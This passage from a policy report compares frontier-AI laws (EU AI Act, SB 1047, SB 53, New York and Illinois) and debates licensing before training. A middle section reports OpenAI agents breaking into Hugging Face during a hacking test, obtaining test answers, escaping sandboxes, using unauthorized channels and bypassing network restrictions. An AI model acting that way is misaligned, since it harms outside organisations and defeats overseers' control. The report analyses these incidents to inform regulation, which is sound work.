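The company spreads the run evenly over 96 days, so its computers perform 5 × 10^24 operations a day. The running total reaches 10^25 at the end of day 2 and 10^26 at the end of day 20. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the company needs about 145,000 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $670 million, far above SB 1047's floor of $100 million.

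The company finishes estimating its compute on 11 January 2027. Training starts on 1 March and ends on 4 June. Staff begin using the model for their own work on 7 June, and the company releases it on 1 September.

The table is for a hypothetical company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice and develops the model partly in New York and Illinois. The SB 1047 row shows what the bill would have required if Newsom had signed it and the state had kept the compute threshold at 10^26.

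| Law | Planning | Training | Internal use | Release | Could anyone refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission by 25 January | Assess and reduce systemic risk, and secure the model | The same, though the Act may not apply | Model Report by 1 September, or an interim one then and the full one by 22 September | No, but the Commission can later restrict or recall the model |
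| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safeguards in place, and a safety protocol published and sent to the Attorney General, before 1 March | Follow the protocol and be able to shut the run down | Assess the model first; no use at unreasonable risk | No release at unreasonable risk | No official, but a judge could order a halt |
| California SB 53 | Nothing about this run | Follow the company's own framework | Summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months | Transparency report by 1 September | No |
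| New York RAISE Act | A current registration statement | Follow the company's own framework | As in California, unless the state agrees to another schedule | Transparency report by 1 September | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | A current registration statement | Nothing specific in 2027 | As in New York | Transparency report by 1 September | No |

The Illinois row has little in it because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require a framework until 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. The transparency report must still summarize risk assessments made under the company's framework, so in 2027 the company would presumably use the framework it had written for California.

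### What each government knows on day 1

When training starts on 1 March, the European Commission has known about the run for at least five weeks and has an estimate of its size. The duty to notify began when the company finished its estimate, seven weeks before the company's total reaches the EU threshold on day 2. A signatory without a framework would also have had to write one and send it to the AI Office by about the day training started.

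Officials in New York and Illinois know much less. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* reads New York's registration rule, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as a duty to file before development begins. Illinois has nearly the same rule and, according to an engrossed version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly, the same daily fine, but Illinois requires yearly renewal. Officials in either state could have the company's statement on file and still not know that the company was training anything.

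If the company did all its training in Texas, it might not have to register in either state until it made the model available in that state. California would have no new document. Of the four authorities, only the European Commission would therefore be entitled to hear about this American run in advance. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General would have had a redacted safety protocol before the run began.

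The laws also differ in which companies and training runs they cover. A startup with no revenue that carried out the same run would have only the lighter state duties and would not have to register in New York or Illinois. Under the EU's rules and SB 1047, it would have the same duties as the large laboratory, because those duties do not depend on revenue. A run one-tenth the size, at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would require a notice in the EU and nothing under the three state laws.

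During internal use, the state laws require a summary only if the company has assessed the risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a duty can encourage companies to skip assessments or make them less rigorous, unless the law sets a minimum standard for them. Also, if the company sent its last quarterly summary on 1 June, the next would not be due until 1 September, when the public could already use the model.

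### An alarming test on day 50

On 19 April, day 50, the company tests the partly trained model and finds signs that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. No law in the table requires the company to send that result to anyone immediately, because nothing has yet gone wrong.

In Europe the company must assess the danger and reduce it. If the AI Office learned of the result, it could evaluate the model, and the Commission could ask the company under Article 93 to reduce a serious risk. The article does not mention halting a training run, although that might be the only way to comply.

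Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop the run if the company ignored the shutdown conditions in its own protocol. In California and New York, a company that had promised in its framework to pause after such a result would risk a fine if it continued, though it could revise the framework instead of pausing.

The run passes 10^26 operations on day 20, and that date matters more for incidents than for paperwork. If an early version of the model caused harm on day 10, the company could argue that no frontier model yet existed under the three state laws, so it had nothing to report.

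### The same run in China and South Korea

Neither China nor South Korea is known to require a government's consent before training either.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that develop a model without offering it to that public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials examine the service and can hold up the filing until they are satisfied. A public launch therefore requires something close to permission, but a laboratory could complete the 96-day run and use the model internally without it.

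South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The criteria for its safety duties include a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which this run reaches on day 20. A covered company must assess and reduce risks throughout the life of its system and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate violations and order a company to stop or correct them, but the company does not need the ministry's approval before training.

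### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Most of their attempts failed, but the agents gained administrative access to internal and production systems, reached some source code, and obtained answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

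KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own.

On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the breach mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the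 weeks before the breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the first signs of the underlying behavior to May.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Reportable? | Could an authority have halted the testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties yes, enforcement powers no | Probably, if the Act covers the test | Not in July, and only indirectly since |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | Probably, within 72 hours | A judge could have |
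| California SB 53 | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No, it starts in January 2027 | Doubtful | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, it starts in January 2027 | Doubtful | No |

### Was the breach reportable in the United States?

All three state laws use California's list of critical safety incidents. Only the last category on that list, deception of the developer, could fit a breach that injured nobody. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the deception must subvert controls or monitoring, occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

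Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions in July and thought the first was arguable, because the agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions but might simply have used every means available to finish the task. They noted that nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports make this condition somewhat easier to meet because OpenAI said its agents had communicated through unauthorized channels, although such channels are not necessarily deceptive.

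They thought the second condition was arguably met. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and did not plan a real attack on another company. California's law excludes only tests meant to provoke the deception in question, and its deception category requires no injury. That makes it broader than KQED's description, which said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running and covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophe.

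The last condition is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena pointed to the limited financial damage and the lack of injuries, which put the breach far from the mass casualties or damage that the law defines as catastrophic. The case for reporting is stronger than this suggests, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. Still, a company could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also judged the breach likely to fall below all three states' thresholds.

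If the breach was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 21 July, California's deadline was 5 August. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report, and California exempts such reports from public records requests. A report would have added little to what OpenAI had already published, because the state requires only the event's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

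SB 1047 would probably have covered the breach. Its final text defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested or a critical failure of the developer's controls. The event did not have to involve deception or injury. The bill's ban on using dangerous models exempted "reasonable" evaluation, so a court might have had to decide whether a hacking test with reduced safeguards was reasonable.

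### Was it reportable in Europe?

The duty in Article 55 to report serious incidents "without undue delay" already applied in July. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The guidance covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the reports due from developers of the most capable models.

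*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers doubt the Act covered the test at all. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the Act's exclusion of research and testing before release does not extend to tests under real-world conditions. That exception may not help the Commission much, because the Act uses "real-world conditions" for trials that a company plans outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan a trial of that kind.

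A stronger argument concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, the first day of the recovered activity, so it could hardly say that model was still awaiting release. The argument is weaker for the internal research model, which mainly drove the attack.

After OpenAI's private briefing, Commission officials said on 31 July that they might follow up more formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a formal incident report on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the company reported another incident, from the spring, though the Commission would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that the Commission knew of a third incident, known as RubyGems,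 but had received no formal report. It adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

The Commission has published a template for serious incident reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### Could anyone have halted the work?

No authority in the table could have stopped the testing in July 2026. The Commission came closest, but its enforcement powers began about three weeks after the attack ended. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for using them had 36 people.

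A rule requiring permission before training would not necessarily have prevented the breach either, because the agents attacked during an evaluation, when much of the training was already over. A license could have helped if it had set conditions for later testing, such as the security measures that *Certified Safe* would have companies agree on before they start. It could also have let an inspector look into the warning signs from May, though the inspector might have missed what OpenAI missed.

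### What the developers stopped themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some work that summer without a known government order. KQED reported that on 20 July, the day before OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, the company disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model left its test environment. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also paused the parts of its internal work on GPT-6 Astra, its next model, that did not meet stricter controls.

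Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra to selected customers six days later.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a wider pause, covering other training and testing of its most capable models and use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents earlier that summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

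Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This decision concerned release, whereas the August and September pauses had interrupted training.

Anthropic responded to the breach by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs, Hardwareluxx reported. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. On 31 August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated training tasks) for several weeks.

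Opponents of licensing can fairly say that these companies interrupted valuable work without a permit system, and sooner than most legal proceedings could have forced them to. But OpenAI did so only after its agents had attacked another company and it had missed weeks of warnings. Each company also chose what to stop and when to restart. Even under a permission rule, the companies would have made the decision to restart unless the rule required new approval after an incident.

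Anthropic had pledged in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It still paused some work in the summer, but only for a few weeks and in response to a particular problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED.

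SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy. If the pledge was part of the framework that California requires, the company had to publish and justify the change, but the state could not make it keep the original pledge.

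## Arguments about what a regulator could know before training

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into other organizations' systems. An official asked to approve a training run would have no such behavior to examine, because the model would not exist yet. Critics conclude that permission before training would require a judgment that officials cannot make. Their other objections concern the timing of such a law, the shortage of qualified staff, the use of compute as a threshold and the effect on competition. Some of these objections apply equally to permission before release, and a few even to a plain duty to notify.

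### Judging a model that does not exist

Licensing works best when a regulator can test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, as crash tests imitate common road accidents. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue that general-purpose models do not fit this pattern, because nobody knows all their uses when a company creates them. Before training, a regulator has no model to test, and even a trained model can gain abilities later if someone trains it further, finds a better way to instruct it or connects it to other software.

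A regulator would get little help from past experience either. *Certified Safe* reports that American rules for commercial rocket launches cap expected casualties at 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. *Certified Safe* also quotes *An FDA for AI?* (2024), in which Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar of the FDA, and Carson Ezell wrote that approval regulation operates with "large samples and well-defined risks", and that AI does not meet those conditions.

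Officials could check a lot without predicting everything the model will do. Under the procedure in *Certified Safe*, much of a company's application to train a model would concern the company's own conduct.

| What the company submits | What an official could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Security at each data center and wherever the company will store the model | Whether the defenses meet the required level | Whether they would stop a hostile state |
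| Planned compute and schedule | Whether they are consistent with the model's design and the chips reserved | Little |
| Forecast test scores at set points in the run, with margins of error | Whether they follow from earlier models and known trends | Whether new abilities will appear suddenly |
| Safety measures, including tests of the partly trained model | Whether the tests are frequent enough and the measures are in place | Whether the tests will reveal every danger |

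An authorization could also contain a stopping rule. In *Certified Safe*, a company that underestimates its model's abilities risks a pause in training. In the 96-day example, an authorization could have required the company to stop and report after the alarming test on day 50.

The risk of theft is another reason to act before training. A trained model is in effect a file, and anyone who steals it gets the benefit of the training run without paying for it, even if the company never releases the model. A rule that applies only at release comes too late to prevent this. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is cautious about new regulation, but he considers training security the least controversial of the current proposals.

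He was endorsing security requirements, however, and a law can impose those without making anyone wait for approval. SB 1047 would have imposed them this way. Requiring permission adds an inspection before the training run, when officials can still prevent a theft. Whether the inspection is worth the delay depends on how many companies would otherwise neglect their security.

Because measurement is difficult, a regulator cannot issue a training permit that certifies the future model as safe, but it could issue one based on security, testing plans and stopping rules. Measurement is also difficult at release, even though officials could then test the model. *Certified Safe* calls listing every requirement a model must meet before release perhaps the most threatening challenge to its own proposal. American rules for large airplanes contain thousands of specific conditions, including one that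 requires a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. Each rule addresses a danger that somebody had thought of, but the dangers of AI are much less familiar. Companies also update their models often, so officials would have to decide which updates need a new license.

A waiting period before training would avoid most of this difficulty because nobody would have to certify anything. Officials would still need grounds for objecting, most obviously security and testing plans.

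### Evidence before rules

*Rules for Robots*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, uses a phrase from a former head of the EPA, "Ready! Fire! Aim!", to describe rules that officials write before they understand the problem. Guha and colleagues describe a scare that might have led to such rules. In 2010 a company announced it had created a life form with a synthetic genome. Commentators feared that amateurs would make new pathogens, and some called for urgent regulation. The worst predictions did not come true, and a later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics.

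Guha and colleagues discussed a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour to students with no scientific training. They found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If the information is that easy to find, licensing language models might do less good than tighter control of laboratories and raw materials.

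A premature rule can also do harm once it is in force. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, warn that specific safety rules can quickly become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. An online post, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, illustrates this with a fictional safety researcher who wants to investigate a danger the official standards don't cover. Her manager tells her that her team's job is to make sure the model passes the standards, which everyone knows are out of date. This should worry people who take catastrophic risk seriously, because it suggests that a bad rule would use up the time of the few people able to find new dangers.

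The "trust but verify" approach behind California's SB 53 responds to this concern by collecting evidence first. Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had written with Guha, later worked on the California report that proposed it. Ziosi and colleagues call the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late may leave society exposed. By November 2026 they thought some hypothetical risks had become documented, since models had exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and entered outside databases. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for cyberattacks than it was in 2024.

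For the gravest harms, regulators may not get evidence until a disaster happens. Congress required safety evidence for new drugs only after the poisonings of 1937, and a released pathogen could kill far more people than those poisonings did before any legislature met. *Certified Safe* describes a common mistake in which regulators assume that no future harm will be much worse than those already seen. But regulators can know that an irreversible harm is possible without knowing which rule would prevent it, so this reply supports precautions in general more than it supports any particular permit.

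A second reply is that under a disclosure law, the state learns mostly what companies have chosen to measure, and it may not be able to check even that. Guha and colleagues, who are skeptical of licensing, also give several reasons to doubt disclosure. In 1994 federal auditors concluded that the accuracy of nutrition information on about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry. Almost 55% of the clinical trials in one sample broke federal rules on reporting results, and officials avoided punishing the sponsors even though fines could reach thousands of dollars a day. A government agency left its facial recognition system out of a public list of its AI uses until researchers pointed out the omission.

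Requiring permission can lead companies to produce evidence. Drug companies run large trials because they cannot sell a drug without them, and the results then help regulators judge later drugs. *Certified Safe* predicts that requiring approval would give AI developers a similar reason to invent better safety tests. If so, a government that does not require safety tests until good ones exist may wait a long time for them.

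Schuett and colleagues suggest a middle course. Governments would start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep models secure, and closely supervise how companies meet them. They would write more specific rules as knowledge improves. This approach suits a duty that officials enforce afterward better than a permit. A company can tolerate some uncertainty about what "secure" means, but that uncertainty is a much bigger problem if an official's interpretation decides whether a training run may begin.

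The argument from missing evidence is strongest against fixed standards for what a model may be able to do, which matter most at release. It is weaker against security conditions for training, because the threat of theft is already well understood. It largely does not apply to a waiting period, which would require few detailed rules and would give officials regular information about planned training runs.

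### Who would review the applications?

*Position* (2024), a paper on technical expertise in AI governance, warns that governments lack tools and talent, which could make some policies counterproductive. It cites Guha and colleagues, who write in their Stanford HAI summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, that a licensing system would need a dedicated agency and clear standards, which would take months or years to establish. Existing offices are small, with 36 people in the European enforcement unit and a first full-time employee in New York's.

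Under a permission rule, developers would pay for delays caused by a shortage of staff at the regulator. Leaving the chips in the earlier example idle would cost about $7 million a day, or $210 million over 30 days.

Supporters of permission reply that agencies acquire expertise when a legislature gives them the task. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA approved its first medical device with AI in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. Yearly approvals rose from 64 in 2018 to 221 in 2023. A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer cases than the FDA. The FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, work that, according to *Certified Safe*, covers about 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities.

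If companies applied to start 20 large runs a year, and ten specialists spent three months on each application, the agency would need about 50 specialists, plus managers and inspectors. Fees from applicants could help pay them, as they do at the FDA. Schuett and colleagues think regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. If so, a small expert staff would be more useful.

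However, agencies do not always get the expertise and money a new task requires, as EPA's continuing backlog of new chemicals suggests. FDA did shorten its median review of a new drug, from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications by 2018. But researchers cited by Guha and colleagues found that it may have saved time by relying on less evidence. Even ten months is more than three times as long as the 96-day run.

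Lorica also expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people, but he would like independent bodies to do the assessments rather than the companies themselves. His model is Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. He warns against copying the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many risky securities before the financial crisis.

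A regulator's lack of capacity is an argument against requiring permission before training or at release, though probably a stronger one at release. Officials would have to test the model itself at that stage and keep up with its updates, whereas before training they would mostly read plans and inspect security. If developers could proceed once a waiting period ended, an understaffed agency would not delay them for long, but some training runs would go ahead unexamined.

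### Compute as a measure of risk

In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones. Guha and colleagues cite a drug-discovery model that ran on a company's own server. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. Such a model would almost certainly fall far below 10^25 FLOP, and most frontier laws cover only general-purpose models anyway.

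Better methods also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. *Certified Safe* reports that the compute used in training has grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, and that algorithms have improved at a similar rate. If an ability took 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement fell fourfold each year, it would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 6 × 10^24 after two, which is below even the EU's threshold. At the prices in the earlier example, the cost would fall from about $140 million to about $2 million in three years.

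Small models that beat large ones are weaker evidence than they seem. Mistral-7B, released in late 2023 with 7 billion parameters, outscored the best model of 2021, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, on a widely used test. But by the usual formula, a model with one-fortieth of the parameters needs as much training compute if its developer trains it on 40 times as many tokens.

Companies may also design around a limit. Nvidia responded to American export controls by making a slower chip for China that fell below the performance threshold, and Guha and colleagues expect AI developers to try similar workarounds.

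Compute is still useful for choosing which runs to examine, because new abilities are likely to appear first in the largest runs and a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts. *Certified Safe* treats the compute threshold as a filter and would let officials add models below it that have an unusual design or unusually high expected abilities. This would catch some efficient models, but only if officials heard about them.

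The efficiency figures suggest that requiring permission for large runs mostly delays new abilities. If officials refuse a run, another developer might reach the same ability a few years later with a run too small for any threshold to catch. The delay could still be valuable if governments and companies used it to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. Lowering the threshold every year would catch some of these smaller runs, but it would also cover many more developers. Guha and colleagues counted over 120,000 models on Hugging Face and thought that even a small proportion of them could overwhelm a registration system.

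This argument counts mainly against rules that apply before training, since an authority deciding about release can use test results as well as compute. A notice or a waiting period needs the same trigger as a permit and would miss the same models, but it would burden developers less when the threshold catches a harmless model. The developer would spend a few hours on paperwork for a notice, or a month in a waiting period, instead of waiting indefinitely for approval.

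### Established companies, newcomers and open models

Licensing can protect the companies it is supposed to control. A large company can more easily afford the cost of approval, and an agency that deals with the same few companies for years may come to serve their interests, a problem known as regulatory capture. Guha and colleagues point to the pharmaceutical industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers all research and development, so only part of it is due to regulation. Some companies that might benefit from AI licensing asked for it. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed it to the Senate in 2023, and Microsoft wanted licenses for large models and the data centers that host them.

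The blog post *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024) argues that regulation should favor newcomers because AI seems safer when power over it is less concentrated. It credits open-source developers with most of the recent progress in AI safety and calls requiring prior approval for all actions "massively onerous".

A permit requirement for only the largest runs would be much narrower than that. At the same assumed prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the requirement would not affect students, most small companies or people who adapt existing models. Well-funded startups would have the most to lose, because they may have nothing to sell until the run is finished, whereas an established laboratory can earn money from its current products while it waits. *Certified Safe* accepts that small or new companies may need subsidies to bear the cost.

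Capture is harder to prevent because few people understand frontier models and they move between a small number of employers. For example, an adviser to Ziosi and colleagues has since joined OpenAI, and two of the contributors joined Anthropic and a state agency, though these moves do not suggest that anyone acted improperly. A licensing authority would have to recruit from the same group and could lose staff to the companies it licensed.

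Requiring permission to release a model would be harder on open-model developers than requiring permission to train one. Publication is irreversible, so a cautious regulator would have good reason to refuse permission. A refusal would also prevent outsiders from examining the model and finding flaws, which Guha and colleagues count among the benefits of openness. A training permit based on security would only require the developer to protect the model until the developer chose to publish it.

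Lighter rules also have this problem. When an executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, large agencies coped more easily than small ones, and Guha and colleagues expect the same of companies under disclosure laws. The revenue thresholds in the state laws reduce this burden. A waiting period would still delay a startup, but the startup would know the maximum wait and could plan its financing around it.

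### The case for a waiting period

If the company in the earlier example had filed a notice when it finished its compute estimate on 11 January, a 30-day wait would have ended on 10 February. Training began on 1 March, so no chips would have stood idle. The EU's rule already requires a notice at about that time. Beyond that notice, the company would have had to write a fuller document covering security, tests and stopping rules, and it would have risked a new wait if it changed its plans late in February.

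A waiting period before training would achieve little unless officials could stop a run they found unsafe. They would need a power like FDA's clinical hold, and the law would have to state the grounds for using it, such as inadequate security or the lack of a stopping rule. It would also have to settle who must go to court if the developer objects. The original Toxic Substances Control Act put that burden on EPA.

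Drug law offers some evidence that a short wait can work. FDA had only 60 days to block an unsafe drug when one of its medical officers, Frances Kelsey, rejected the application for thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects. *Certified Safe* notes that the drug caused 17 cases of these defects in the United States and that most of the harm occurred abroad. Congress nevertheless lengthened the review period and gave the agency power over clinical trials.

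Opponents of licensing can instead conclude from this history that waiting periods tend to grow. In the chemicals law, a wait became a permission requirement. A company that accepts a 30-day wait before training could reasonably fear that a later legislature will turn it into a permission requirement too.

People who favor permission have the opposite concern, that a busy agency would let a dangerous run begin by missing a deadline. The mistake would be less serious before training than before release, because the law could still require tests of the finished model. But a model can be stolen or used dangerously inside the company before it is released. *Certified Safe* itself suggests that a first licensing system might require permission only for release, and add permission to train once models become more attractive to thieves. Until then, a waiting period like the one the American AI Security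 Act would impose before release could apply to training.

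## Legal limits and political pressure

To require permission before training, a legislature would also need the legal power and enough votes. Lawyers have raised constitutional objections to licensing AI, and politicians have warned of losing the industry to China. Officials have stated their reasons publicly, but claims about their actual motives are mostly inference.

### Could a state license training done elsewhere?

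A company can have its offices in San Francisco and its chips in Texas, so a California license for training AI models might have to apply to training done in another state. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not burden such commerce too heavily, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause.

Elon Musk's company xAI relied on this doctrine in April 2026, when it sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that Colorado was regulating conduct beyond its borders, because the law applied to any system that affected even one resident, wherever it was built. xAI also argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce outweighed its local benefit, which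 is a test courts apply to state laws. Both arguments would be stronger against a state license for training models. Colorado's law at least required an effect on someone in the state, but a California training license could cover a model trained in Texas that never reached anyone in California.

In 2023, the Supreme Court weakened the argument that a state may not pass laws that affect conduct beyond its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. By analogy, California would have a good argument for banning the sale of any model that its developer had trained without approval. It would be much harder for California to ban the training itself if the company trained the model in another state and never offered it in California, so a company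 willing to give up Californian customers could train without a license.

Neither problem explains why the states have not required approval before release, because a company that sells a model to Californians does business in California.

### Does the First Amendment protect training?

The First Amendment prevents federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech. If training or publishing a model counts as speech, a license requirement is a "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts distrust such rules more than they distrust punishment after the speech.

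Mark and Scher (2025), who both work for organizations concerned with AI safety, conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a licensing system for frontier models would probably be constitutional. They begin with a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a federal license requirement for an encryption program he had written as an academic project. The courts protected his source code, which people can read, but on Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, which only a machine reads.

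Some writers compare a model's parameters to object code, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to explain an idea to another person. The First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, since engineers write, read and discuss them. But a training permit would restrict running an algorithm on a huge number of chips, and engineers could still publish the algorithm.

Even if a court decided that a license restricted speech, the license might survive. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for in such licenses:

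- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify any refusal

A court would also ask whether the rule depended on the content of the speech. If it didn't, the government would only need to show a substantial link to an important interest. If it did, for example by targeting instructions for making a biological weapon, the rule would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That test is harder to pass, but the Supreme Court has upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think biological weapons would fit this precedent well, while some courts might find the loss of control over an AI system too abstract.

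Opponents can reply that courts cannot separate what a language model does from what it expresses, because its function is to produce language. People also use models to speak, and restrictions on the tools of speech can violate the First Amendment. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. Mandatory safety tests could also change what models say on unrelated subjects, because training a model to stop one behavior often affects others. xAI made a related argument in Colorado, saying the state would force it to redesign or retrain its model, Grok, to reflect the state's view of fairness.

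These objections are strongest against a release license that depends on a model's answers. They are weaker against a training permit based on data-center security and a duty to stop after an alarming test, because neither condition depends on the opinions the model will express. The requirement of a prompt decision is a bigger problem for training permits, because a court that saw the permit as a restraint on speech would probably object if an authority could block a run by never replying. A firm deadline would help, and would also make the permit more like a waiting period.

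The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech, so both sides are predicting how it would rule. xAI also challenged Colorado's disclosure duties as compelled speech, but courts usually accept factual disclosures more readily than prior restraints. That gives a cautious legislator some reason to prefer notification.

Mark and Scher see a larger obstacle in administrative law. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it takes on a power of great economic and political importance, so a federal licensing system would need a new statute. Even then, the agency's procedures might be too slow to keep up with AI.

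Officials do not appear to have used these arguments to explain their decisions. Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 cited neither doctrine. Hochul's complaint that New York's RAISE Act lacked specificity came closest to a legal objection, but it concerned the bill's drafting rather than the state's power to pass it.

### Training outside the European Union

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its main legal basis is the EU's power to harmonize rules for its internal market. That power would be a weak basis for requiring a license for a training run in Texas if the company never meant to sell the model in Europe.

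The EU can set conditions on what a company does abroad if the company wants European customers. Under the Act's preamble, providers should already respect EU copyright law wherever they train, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin before a training run in the United States starts. The EU could similarly bar a model from its market unless the Commission had approved its training. The company could still train the model in Texas without approval, but it could not then sell the model in Europe.

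The EU's legal basis for regulating AI is its power over the internal market, so it can control training only through rules on sales, much as the Commerce Clause might limit California. No EU institution proposed a permission rule, so this limit probably did not prevent one.

### Fear of losing developers

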